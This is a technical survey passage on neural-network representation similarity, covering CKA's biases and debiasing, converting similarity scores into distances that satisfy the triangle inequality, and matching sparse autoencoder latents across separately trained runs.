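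Centered kernel alignment (CKA) remains sensitive to outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports that perturbing 2% of the inputs strongly enough reduced CKA to nearly zero on both synthetic and real data. The alternatives it proposes use only the order of the distances between inputs, so how much outliers can change the result depends on how many there are, not how far away they are.

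### Too many units and too few inputs

CKA can also be high for unrelated layers. Every input has a large positive dot product with itself, so both similarity matrices have large values on the diagonal. If a layer has many units compared with the number of inputs, random activation vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the other entries are small in comparison. Both matrices then look like the identity matrix, and therefore like each other. For random matrices, Murphy and colleagues give an approximation that simplifies to

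$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{p_1}\right)\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{p_2}\right)}}$$

Without bias correction, linear CKA between two random layers of 512 units is 0.01 with 50,000 inputs but 0.42 with 720. With 100,000 units in each layer and 1,000 inputs, it is 0.99.

The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentered similarity matrices with their diagonals set to zero. Debiased CKA replaces each of the three sums in the original formula with the corresponding version of

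$$\frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1}}{N-2} + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(N-1)(N-2)}\right]$$

The second and third terms perform the centering without reintroducing the diagonal. The score can now be negative, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) interprets a value near zero as no more agreement than expected by chance.

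Murphy and colleagues showed that debiasing CKA can reverse a conclusion. They compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was high even when they replaced the scans with random numbers, and it fell only slightly when they shuffled which scan went with which picture. Debiased CKA was zero in both cases and slightly positive for the correctly ordered scans. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA was the same with and without shuffling, and debiased CKA showed no similarity.

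Debiasing needs a reasonable number of inputs on which the features are active. On the six inputs of the running example, it gives 1.00 for A and B and −0.25 for the other two pairs of features. Each feature is active on only two inputs, so only one pair of inputs has a non-zero entry off the diagonal of its matrix. A and B share this pair and its value, 3 × 4 = 12. The overlap between A and C on input 2 lies on the diagonal, so debiasing removes it. For single sparse features, ordinary correlation is more informative, and the inflation that debiasing corrects is negligible for one unit.

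The correction also assumes that one has recorded all the units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that with a sample of *Q* units from each of two layers, debiased CKA is too low by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{\gamma_1 - 1}{Q_1}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\gamma_2 - 1}{Q_2}\right)}}$$

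where γ is the effective number of dimensions of the full layer. Two perfectly matching layers with 300 effective dimensions would score about 0.40 if one recorded 200 units from each. Chun and colleagues derive an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. This matters mainly for brain recordings, because researchers can usually record every unit in an artificial network, but it also applies to anyone who saves memory by keeping a random subset of units.

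Published CKA values are therefore comparable only if they were computed the same way. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that variants give different values on the same data, depending on the kernel, the estimator and whether the score is converted into an angle. The number of inputs also matters. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) uses 10,000 images for linear CKA and 30,000 for CKA with an RBF kernel and a small σ. The RBF scores still varied slightly more from sample to sample.

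### Curved relationships between layers

Two layers can place the same inputs close together and still have a low CKA, even with enough inputs and no outliers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) considers pairs of layers in which the distances between inputs have the same order, but the distances in one layer are a curved function of those in the other. Every input has the same nearest neighbours in both layers, yet the curvature alone can push CKA below a chosen threshold. RSA with Spearman correlation would give these layers a score of 1 because it uses only the ranks of the distances.

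Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino raise a related objection. Suppose one layer arranges the inputs on a flat sheet and another on the same sheet rolled up. Distances along the sheet are identical, but rolling shortens the straight-line distances between points on neighbouring turns, so CKA and Procrustes give a large difference. Their measure compares how each network locally stretches the space of inputs, so it gives no difference between the two sheets. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, also avoid CKA for strongly curved data. They find each input's nearest neighbour in one layer and check its rank among that input's neighbours in the other.

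These alternatives define similarity differently from CKA, so a disagreement with it does not by itself mean that either measure is wrong. The next layer usually begins with a linear map, whose output can differ greatly depending on whether the activations lie on a flat sheet or a rolled one. Straight-line geometry is therefore relevant for predicting what a linear readout can extract, while neighbour ranks are better for testing whether two layers group the same inputs together.

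## Converting similarity scores into distances

Cosine similarity, correlation, IoU, SSIM and CKA are similarity scores, but clustering and search software usually expects distances. The simplest conversion is to subtract the score from 1. For example, *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) measures the distance between two layers as 1 − CKA. Subtraction preserves the ranking of pairs from most to least similar, but the result often violates the triangle inequality, which some software relies on.

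### What makes a distance a metric

A distance *d* is a metric if it has four properties for all objects *x*, *y* and *z*:

1. $d(x, y)$ is never negative.
2. $d(x, y)$ is zero if *x* and *y* are identical, and only then.
3. $d(x, y) = d(y, x)$.
4. $d(x, z) \le d(x, y) + d(y, z)$.

The fourth property is the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through *y* is never shorter than the direct route. Most of the scores covered so far are symmetric, so their conversions have the third property, but the second and fourth are harder to satisfy.

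Some search indexes need the triangle inequality to avoid computing every distance. Suppose a program has stored the distance from one reference latent *p* to every other latent and must find the nearest neighbour of a latent *q*. By the triangle inequality, the distance $d(q, x)$ to any other latent *x* is at least $d(q, p) - d(p, x)$. If that bound exceeds the smallest distance found so far, the program can rule out *x* without computing $d(q, x)$. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) mentions search trees and faster versions of *k*-means clustering that depend on such bounds. Newer work on searching large collections of vectors, such as *TRIM* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), builds on the same idea.

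A program that compares the query with every candidate needs only the order of the distances, as do evaluations based on rank correlation. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ranked pairs of networks by 1 − CKA and other measures, and compared the rankings with differences in the networks' behaviour. They note that their distances may violate the triangle inequality, which does not matter for this test.

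Most clustering programs accept any table of distances, even one that violates the triangle inequality. But Solo (2019), in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance*, argues that clusters are coherent only if two objects close to a third are also close to each other, which the triangle inequality guarantees.

### One minus cosine, the chord and the angle

One minus the cosine similarity *s* violates the triangle inequality in the running example. The table compares it with two alternatives: the angle between the two activation patterns, in radians, and the *chord*, $\sqrt{2 - 2s}$.

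| Pair | Cosine | 1 − cosine | Chord | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| A and C | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| B and C | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Detour from B to C through A | – | 0.40 | 1.13 | 1.16 |

With 1 − cosine, the detour from B to C through A is shorter than the direct distance, so a search program could miss the right answer. Suppose it looks for C's nearest neighbour, uses B as the reference latent, and has already found a candidate at a distance of 0.40. It would calculate that A is at least 0.52 − 0.04 = 0.48 from C and skip it, although A is only 0.36 away. With the chord or the angle, the detour is longer than the direct route, and the program would not skip A.

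The chord always satisfies the triangle inequality because it is an ordinary straight-line distance. If *u* and *v* are the two patterns, each divided by its length, then

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = u \cdot u + v \cdot v - 2\,u \cdot v = 2 - 2s$$

The quantity 1 − *s* violates the triangle inequality because it is half the square of the chord, and squaring exaggerates long distances. Three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have distances of 1, 1 and 2, but squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. The violation also occurs in ordinary cases. For any three vectors in a plane with 10° between neighbours, 1 − *s* adds up to 0.03 over the two steps but is 0.06 between the outer vectors.

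Although 1 − *s* can violate the triangle inequality, its square root satisfies it, so the distance between two objects is never more than twice the sum of their distances to a third. Solo warns that, without the triangle inequality, two objects close to a third could be arbitrarily far apart. This is true in general, but the bound rules it out for 1 − *s*, so clustering with 1 − *s* is less risky than his argument suggests.

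The proof for the angle takes one more step. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be vectors of length 1, with angle $\theta_1$ between *x* and *y* and $\theta_2$ between *y* and *z*. Split *x* and *z* into a part along *y* and a part perpendicular to it:

$$x = \cos\theta_1\, y + \sin\theta_1\, u, \qquad z = \cos\theta_2\, y + \sin\theta_2\, v$$

Here *u* and *v* are perpendicular to *y* and have length 1, so their dot product is at least −1. Therefore

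$$x \cdot z = \cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2 + \sin\theta_1\sin\theta_2\,(u \cdot v) \;\ge\; \cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$$

A larger cosine means a smaller angle, so the angle between *x* and *z* is at most $\theta_1 + \theta_2$.

This inequality also gives a bound on an unknown cosine. Given the similarities of A with B and with C, the cosine of B and C must be at least 0.40. The chord gives a weaker bound of 0.36. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) points out that a tighter bound should let a search program skip more candidates.

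Rounding can distort the distances between near-duplicates. The largest single-precision number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a chord of 0.0003, so one rounding error can make identical vectors look slightly different. If rounding pushes a cosine above 1, the chord and the angle are undefined. Clipping scores to the range from −1 to 1 before converting them prevents this. *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021) avoids the conversion by applying the triangle inequality for angles directly to cosines, which saves the time spent on square roots and arccosines.

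### Conversions for the main measures

If a score $s$ is a dot product of unit vectors and each object has one fixed vector, then $\sqrt{1 - s}$ satisfies the triangle inequality, by the same proof as for the chord. Solo credits this general result to Gower and Legendre. It applies to the decoder, activation and causal similarities of SAE latents because Suvorikova and colleagues show that all three are cosines between vectors that are fixed for each latent.

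Van Dongen and Enright also use the rule that a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality still satisfies it after any increasing transformation that starts at zero and never becomes steeper, such as a square root. A transformation that curves upwards from zero, such as squaring, can produce a distance that violates the inequality.

In the table, *r* is a Pearson or Spearman correlation. For SSIM, *l* is the luminance term of a window and *q* is the product of its contrast and structure terms.

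| Score | Distance | Range | Triangle inequality | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine *s* | $1 - s$ | 0 to 2 | No | Half a squared chord |
| Cosine *s* | $\sqrt{2 - 2s}$ | 0 to 2 | Yes | Straight line between unit vectors |
| Cosine *s* | $\arccos s$ | 0 to π | Yes | Angle between vectors |
| Correlation *r* | $\sqrt{(1 - r)/2}$ | 0 to 1 | Yes | Half the chord between centered patterns |
| Absolute correlation | $1 - \lvert r \rvert$ | 0 to 1 | No | Curves upwards from zero as a function of the angle |
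| Absolute correlation | $\arccos \lvert r \rvert$ | 0 to π/2 | Yes | Angle between lines |
| IoU (Jaccard) | $1 - \text{IoU}$ | 0 to 1 | Yes | Probability argument below |
| JS divergence, in bits | $\sqrt{\text{JS}}$ | 0 to 1 | Yes | JS is a squared distance in a suitable space |
| SSIM, one window | $\sqrt{2 - l - q}$ | 0 to below 1.73 | Yes | Combines two metrics |
| LPIPS | $\sqrt{\text{LPIPS}}$ | From 0, maximum depends on weights | Yes | LPIPS is a sum of squared distances |
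| DreamSim *D* | $\sqrt{2D}$ | 0 to 2 | Yes | *D* is 1 minus a cosine |
| CKA | $\arccos \text{CKA}$ | 0 to π/2 | Yes | Angle between similarity matrices |

Bykov and colleagues compare units using the scaled root in the fourth row, which they write as $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - r}$. It gives 0.17 for A and B, 0.52 for A and C, and 0.62 for B and C. Uncorrelated features have a distance of 0.71, and only features with $r = -1$ have a distance of 1.

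#### Overlap scores and divergences

IoU is an exception because subtracting it from 1 gives a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. If the probe inputs are shuffled, the probability that two features first activate on the same input equals their IoU, so 1 − IoU is the probability that they first activate on different inputs. For any three features A, B and C, if B and C first activate on different inputs, then A's first input must differ from at least one of theirs. The distance between B and C therefore cannot exceed the sum of the distances from A to B and from A to C.

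Unlike 1 − IoU, 1 − Dice can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose one feature is active only on input 1, another only on input 2, and a third on both. The first two are a distance of 1 apart, but each is only 1/3 from the third, so the two shorter distances add up to only 2/3. Converting Dice to IoU first, with IoU = Dice/(2 − Dice), solves the problem.

Even in the running example, the JS divergence satisfies the triangle inequality only after we take its square root. The divergences between B and A and between A and C add up to 0.444 bits, less than the 0.507 bits between B and C. The square roots are 0.12 for A and B, 0.65 for A and C, and 0.71 for B and C, which satisfy the inequality.

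#### Image distances

Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, show that 1 − *l* and 1 − *q* violate the triangle inequality but that their square roots satisfy it. The two roots combine like the sides of a right triangle to give $\sqrt{2 - l - q}$. This is not quite $\sqrt{1 - \text{SSIM}}$, because

$$1 - lq = (2 - l - q) - (1 - l)(1 - q)$$

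If the two windows have the same average brightness, the last term is zero and the expressions are equal. On 1,700 distorted photographs, a score based on the combined metric correlated with SSIM at 0.967. It agreed slightly less well with human ratings across the full set, which included large changes in brightness.

The same reasoning applies to DISTS. Its texture and structure terms have the same form as *l* and *q*, and its weights add up to 1, so DISTS is a weighted sum of squared metrics. Its square root satisfies the triangle inequality if no weight is negative.

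LPIPS is a sum of squared differences, so it can violate the triangle inequality even though it is called a distance. If three images have activation vectors of (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1) at every position of a single layer, and all weights are 1, LPIPS is 0.59 between the first and second images, 0.59 between the second and third, and 2 between the first and third. Taking the square root fixes this, as it does for DreamSim. "Procrustes distance" can mean either the distance or its square, and Ding, Denain and Steinhardt use the squared version.

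#### Whole layers

The arccosine of CKA satisfies the triangle inequality because CKA is a cosine. Subtracting CKA from 1 can give values that violate the inequality, even for the single features of the running example. There, 1 − CKA is 0.12 for A and B, 0.78 for A and C, and 0.95 for B and C, and 0.95 is more than the sum of the other two values, 0.90.

In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), Williams, Kornblith and colleagues proved that the arccosines of Procrustes similarity and the mean CCA correlation are also metrics. They also checked how often one minus the Procrustes similarity violates the triangle inequality in real data. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs had a distance greater than the length of a path through other regions. For an early layer of image classifiers with different architectures, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs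 had such violations. They had expected violations to be more likely in large collections with many similar members, because the arccosine curves most sharply where the similarity is close to 1.

#### The pair-wise EA distance

A distance formula with a square root can still violate the triangle inequality if an object's vector changes from one comparison to the next. The pair-wise form of the EA distance has this problem because a unit's vector depends on its partner. In the running example, using only the top input of each feature, A is 0.14 from B and 0 from C, but B and C are 0.45 apart. The layer-wise form avoids the problem because each unit has the same vector in every comparison.

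### Different objects at distance zero

Most of these distances are not strictly metrics, because they are zero between objects that differ only in ways the score ignores. For example, the arccosine of CKA is zero between a layer and a rotated copy of it, and 1 − IoU is zero between A and B because they are active on the same inputs.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution: require a distance of zero only between objects that count as equivalent, which means deciding which changes should not matter. The triangle inequality still holds, so two objects at distance zero have the same distance to everything else. For example, A and B both have a 1 − IoU distance of 2/3 from C. Removing duplicates at distance zero therefore loses the differences that the measure ignores.

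A distance can also be close to zero for objects that look very different. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) took 30 photographs and made a slightly noisy copy of each. They then changed each photograph as much as they could towards a different picture without exceeding the noisy copy's LPIPS distance from the original. In pixel distance, the resulting images were on average 16 times as far from the originals as the noisy copies were, and they looked very different. These images came from a deliberate attack, but feature visualizations also come from optimization, so a small LPIPS distance between two of them is worth checking by eye.

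Kettunen and colleagues averaged LPIPS over random shifts, flips, colour changes and rescalings of both images, along with some changes to the network. The figure fell from 16 to 3, and the averaged version agreed with human choices about as well as ordinary LPIPS.

Cosine similarity is undefined for features that are never active on the probe set, so researchers have to leave them out or assign them a distance by convention.

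### Negative similarities

A negative cosine or correlation can mean that two features are opposites, and conversions differ in how they treat this case. The angle, the chord and the scaled root give exact opposites the maximum distance. The angle between lines, $\arccos \lvert r \rvert$, gives them distance zero because a line has no preferred direction. Another distance that ignores sign is $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, the sine of that angle. For single features, it equals $\sqrt{1 - \text{CKA}}$.

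A third option treats opposites as unrelated by capping the angle at 90°, which preserves the triangle inequality. The three options can give different nearest neighbours. The next table uses the Pearson correlations between A, B and C on only the first three probe inputs, where two of the correlations are negative.

| Pair | Correlation | Opposites farthest apart | Opposites identical | Opposites unrelated |
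|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 28° | 28° | 28° |
| A and C | −0.04 | 92° | 88° | 90° |
| B and C | −0.50 | 120° | 60° | 90° |

C's nearest neighbour is A in the first case and B in the second. In the third case, A and B are equally far from C.

The best option depends on whether the sign of the similarity is meaningful. It is meaningful for the decoder directions of ReLU latents, so opposite directions should be far apart. The activation cosines of these latents are never negative, so the three options give the same result for them. The chord distance between two such activation patterns is at most 1.41, which occurs when the latents are never active together.

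In an SAE without a ReLU, flipping the signs of a latent's activation and decoder direction together has no effect. Taking absolute values hides this arbitrary flip, but it also hides real opposition between latents. Multiplying the activation cosine by the decoder cosine works better. The product is the cosine similarity between the two latents' contributions to the layer. The flip doesn't change the product, because both factors change sign, but the product is negative when the contributions oppose each other. The chord or angle formula then converts it into a distance as usual.

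### What conversion changes

Any strictly increasing transformation of a distance preserves rankings, so the nearest neighbour under 1 − *s* is also the nearest under the chord and the angle, and the median pair stays the same. Taking the absolute value of a correlation can change rankings because the absolute value is not strictly increasing.

Ratios between distances do depend on the conversion. By 1 − cosine, C is nine times as far from A as B is, but by chord distance it is three times as far. A statement such as "twice as different" is therefore meaningless unless the conversion is stated.

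A threshold can be converted exactly, so that the same pairs pass, but its value changes. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 is the same as requiring a 1 − *s* of at most 0.3, a chord of at most 0.77 or an angle of at most 46°. If someone switches from 1 − *s* to the chord but keeps the cutoff of 0.3, only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.955 will pass.

An average cosine similarity cannot be converted into an average chord distance. Suppose a paper reports an average cosine of 0.57 between matched latents. If every pair has a cosine of 0.57, the average chord is 0.93. If 57% of the pairs match perfectly and the rest have a cosine of zero, the average chord is 0.61. To let readers convert their results, researchers need to publish the individual scores or a histogram.

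The choice of conversion can also change which group of features is closer on average. Suppose a feature has cosines of 0.98 and 0.10 with the two members of one group, and 0.60 with both members of another. The second group is closer by average 1 − *s* (0.40 versus 0.46), but the first is closer by average chord distance (0.77 versus 0.89). The chord gives more weight to differences among very similar pairs, so here one near-duplicate lowers the average more than two moderate matches do.

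The same reversal can occur when several distances for one pair are added together. *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) notes that a weighted sum of metrics is still a metric if the weights are positive, so the sum satisfies the triangle inequality. But the ranking of the sums depends on how each score was converted and on any rescaling before the addition.

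Whether the conversion affects clustering depends on the method. Some methods repeatedly merge the two groups with the smallest distance between their closest members, or between their farthest members. These use only the order of the distances, so they form the same groups after any conversion that preserves this order, although the groups merge at different distances. Methods that average distances can form different groups. When Williams and colleagues clustered the 48 brain regions using one minus the similarity and again using the arccosine, the two trees were about 85% similar. Since only 17 pairs violated the triangle inequality, much of the difference probably comes from the arccosine stretching small distances rather than from the violations.

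## Matching whole sets of features

To compare two dictionaries of latents, researchers start from a table of scores with one row per latent in one dictionary and one column per latent in the other. The order of the rows and columns is arbitrary, because shuffling an SAE's latents leaves its output unchanged. Measuring how much the dictionaries have in common therefore requires a rule for choosing each latent's counterpart, and different rules can give different results for the same table.

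### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignment

Suppose one dictionary has the latents P and Q, the other has X and Y, and the scores are cosine similarities:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Q | 0.88 | 0.20 |

The simplest rule averages the highest score in each row, which gives the *mean maximum cosine*. X is the nearest neighbour of both P and Q, so the average is 0.89. Y has no effect on this result, and neither would any other latent less similar to P and Q than X is. Averaging the highest score in each column instead gives 0.875, so the result depends on the direction of the comparison.

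*One-to-one assignment* uses each latent only once and picks the pairing with the highest total score. Pairing P with X and Q with Y gives an average of 0.55, while pairing P with Y and Q with X gives 0.865. The better pairing leaves out the highest score in the table, P with X, because X is the only good match for Q.

Thousands of latents have too many complete pairings to check one by one, but the *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best one in time that grows with the cube of the dictionary size. It relies on the fact that subtracting a constant from every entry in a row or column of the distance matrix changes the total distance of every complete pairing by the same amount.

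1. Convert the scores to costs by subtracting them from 1. The rows become (0.10, 0.15) and (0.12, 0.80).
2. Subtract the smallest cost in each row, which leaves (0, 0.05) and (0, 0.68).
3. Subtract the smallest remaining cost in each column, which leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.63).
4. Look for a complete pairing that uses only zeros. Here it is P with Y and Q with X. No cost is negative, so no other pairing can be cheaper.

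In larger tables, step 4 often fails at first, and the algorithm then adjusts the constants until such a pairing appears.

Hungarian matching and nearest-neighbour matching usually agree for dictionaries of equal size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbours. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the sets of latents matched under each rule and found an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.978.

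The choice matters more for dictionaries of different sizes. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) compared SAEs with 2,048 and 8,192 latents in a small transformer that generates molecules. The mean maximum cosine was above 0.92 in early layers and lower in deeper ones. A one-to-one assignment would leave 6,144 of the larger dictionary's latents without a partner. If the average covers only the smaller dictionary's latents, a high value does not show whether the larger dictionary's additional latents resemble any in the smaller one.

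Many papers report the share of latents whose match scores above a threshold, usually 0.7. In the example, both matches pass under either one-to-one or nearest-neighbour matching. If the score of P and Y were 0.60 instead of 0.85, the best one-to-one pairing would stay the same, but only one of its two matches would pass. Both nearest-neighbour matches would still pass.

Searching for the best match also raises the similarity expected by chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, but the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.15.

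### What separately trained SAEs have in common

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both saw the same data in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. They matched the two sets of latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder vectors, which determine what activates each latent. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

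By this definition, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Most of the other latents had no close counterpart, though many of these "orphans" had a clear interpretation. Adding more training runs reduced the share of orphans only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

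Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much higher consistency is possible. They measure it with the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC), which is the average absolute cosine between decoder directions under the best one-to-one matching π:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|\cos(d_j, d'_{\pi(j)})\right|$$

They reached a PW-MCC of 0.80 on Pythia-160M with 16,384 latents and a TopK SAE, which keeps only the *k* largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. However, they reported the highest score from a range of training settings, so 0.80 shows what is achievable rather than typical. The absolute value in PW-MCC also counts opposite directions as matches, which is inappropriate for latents with non-negative activations.

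Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The stable share fell sharply when they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the result depends on what the language model learned and not only on how SAEs train.

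Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used a criterion like Paulo and Belrose's on Pythia-70M and found that under 2% of latents were shared across three runs. A penalty on large weights raised this to about 35% of the surviving latents. But only 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived in one such SAE, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

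*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) matched latents in vision models by decoder direction and counted the pairs whose decoder and encoder cosines were both above 0.7. The share was 20% for layer 6 of DINOv2 and 79% for a smaller dictionary at layer 11.

| Source | Model | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner, encoder and decoder cosines ≥ 0.7 | 42% |
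| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean absolute decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest decoder cosine ≥ 0.7 | 75% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Same partner, encoder and decoder cosines > 0.7, three runs | Under 2% |
| Li | DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | Encoder and decoder cosines > 0.7 | 20% |
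| Li | DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | Same | 79% |

### Why the reported numbers differ

Some of the spread comes from how a match is defined. In one of Jedryszek and Crook's experiments, on SAEs trained directly on images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some latent in another run. Only 1.7% of the same latents met the stricter criterion that also uses the encoder.

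The use of a mean in one paper and a share in the other probably explains only part of the gap between their results. About 83% of the pairs that Song and colleagues matched had a cosine above 0.58, so their SAEs would probably still look more consistent than Paulo and Belrose's if both papers reported the share of latents above a decoder threshold.

Dictionary size strongly affects how many features match. In layer 11 of DINOv2, halving the dictionary from 6,144 to 3,072 latents raised Li's share of strong matches from 51% to 79%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap with larger dictionaries, as did *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Li's share also differed by layer. With 6,144 latents, it was 20% at layer 6 and 51% at layer 11.

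Consistency also falls when more latents are active at once. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised *k* from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. Longer training helps, but the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Results differ on which type of SAE is most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs than with TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more consistent, with 81% of latents stable compared with 52% for TopK at similar sparsity, but their ReLU SAE explained less of the layer's variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK). Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU. Their ReLU SAEs had many latents that were rarely active and poorly matched, which lowered the average. The ranking may therefore depend on how many nearly unused latents each training recipe produces.

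Rare latents are generally less consistent. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for those active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequently active. But Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of orphans that were active more often than latents shared by every run.

The chance level also depends on the width of the layer. *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, reports a mean cosine of about 0.35 after one-to-one matching. With 512 latents, that would be no better than chance in a layer of 64 units but far above chance in a layer of 768, where the nearest of 512 random directions has a cosine of about 0.11.

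Two SAEs are independent only if they started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, used the same random seed. Close matches between its SAEs for different layers may therefore partly reflect their common starting point.

### Splitting and shared subspaces

A latent in one dictionary may lack a close counterpart in a second because it has split into several latents there. As explained earlier, the activation similarity between the original and each part is the square root of that part's share of the summed squared activation. For *n* equal parts it is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.71 for two parts and 0.58 for three. With a threshold of 0.7, a feature split in two would therefore count as present in both dictionaries, while a feature split in three would count as missing from the second, even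 though the parts add up to the whole feature in both cases.

When a feature splits into parts that keep its decoder direction, each part's decoder similarity to the original stays at 1, so nearest-neighbour matching pairs all the parts with the original. One-to-one assignment pairs only one part with the original and leaves the others with worse partners or none. Summing the activations of the suspected parts and comparing the total with the original feature's activations tests for splitting directly. If the split is clean, the cosine similarity between the two returns to 1.

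Li tested whether combinations of latents could replace those without a good match. The test removes a latent from the vision model, records the change in the output, δ, and compares it with the change δ′ from removing its counterpart in another SAE. A pair passes if

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the original change. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. A high cosine was not always enough. Of the 512 pairs in layer 6 of DINOv2 with both cosines above 0.7, 208 failed.

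The reason becomes clearer if we compare what the two latents contribute to the layer itself. With decoder similarity *c*, activation similarity ρ, and *r* for the size of the counterpart's activations relative to the original's, the same error measured at the layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

For given *c* and ρ, the error is smallest when *r* equals *c*ρ, and the minimum is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. The error can be 0.25 or less only if *c*ρ is at least 0.87. At a decoder similarity of 0.7, it is at least 0.51 even if the two latents have identical activations. The usual threshold is therefore much too low for finding latents that can replace each other. The error at the layer correctly predicted the result of the output test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, though it can miss differences that arise in later layers.

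Li then replaced the single counterpart with a sum of up to eight latents, or with a weighted sum of all latents in the other SAE. In the setting with the most passes, the number of passes rose from 1,790 of 2,560 with a single counterpart to 1,795 with the sum of up to eight and 1,852 with the weighted sum. In each setting, the weighted sum passed for at most 11 of the pairs that did not have both cosines above 0.7. Clean splits therefore seem to explain few of the missing matches in these SAEs.

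Another explanation, from Gerasimov and colleagues, is that two SAEs may describe the same region of activation space with different axes. Suppose three latents in one SAE have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another have (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The two sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7.

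Li's weighted sums could not correct for this. If each latent's activation is the input's projection onto its direction, no fixed weighted sum of the second SAE's contributions equals the contribution of a single latent from the first. The sums' failure is therefore compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation.

In GPT-2, the directions that best summarized the unstable latents in one run also described those in other runs well, which supports this explanation. The researchers then built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a plane within a 32-dimensional space. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this shows one way instability can arise, and that some unstable latents may have other causes.

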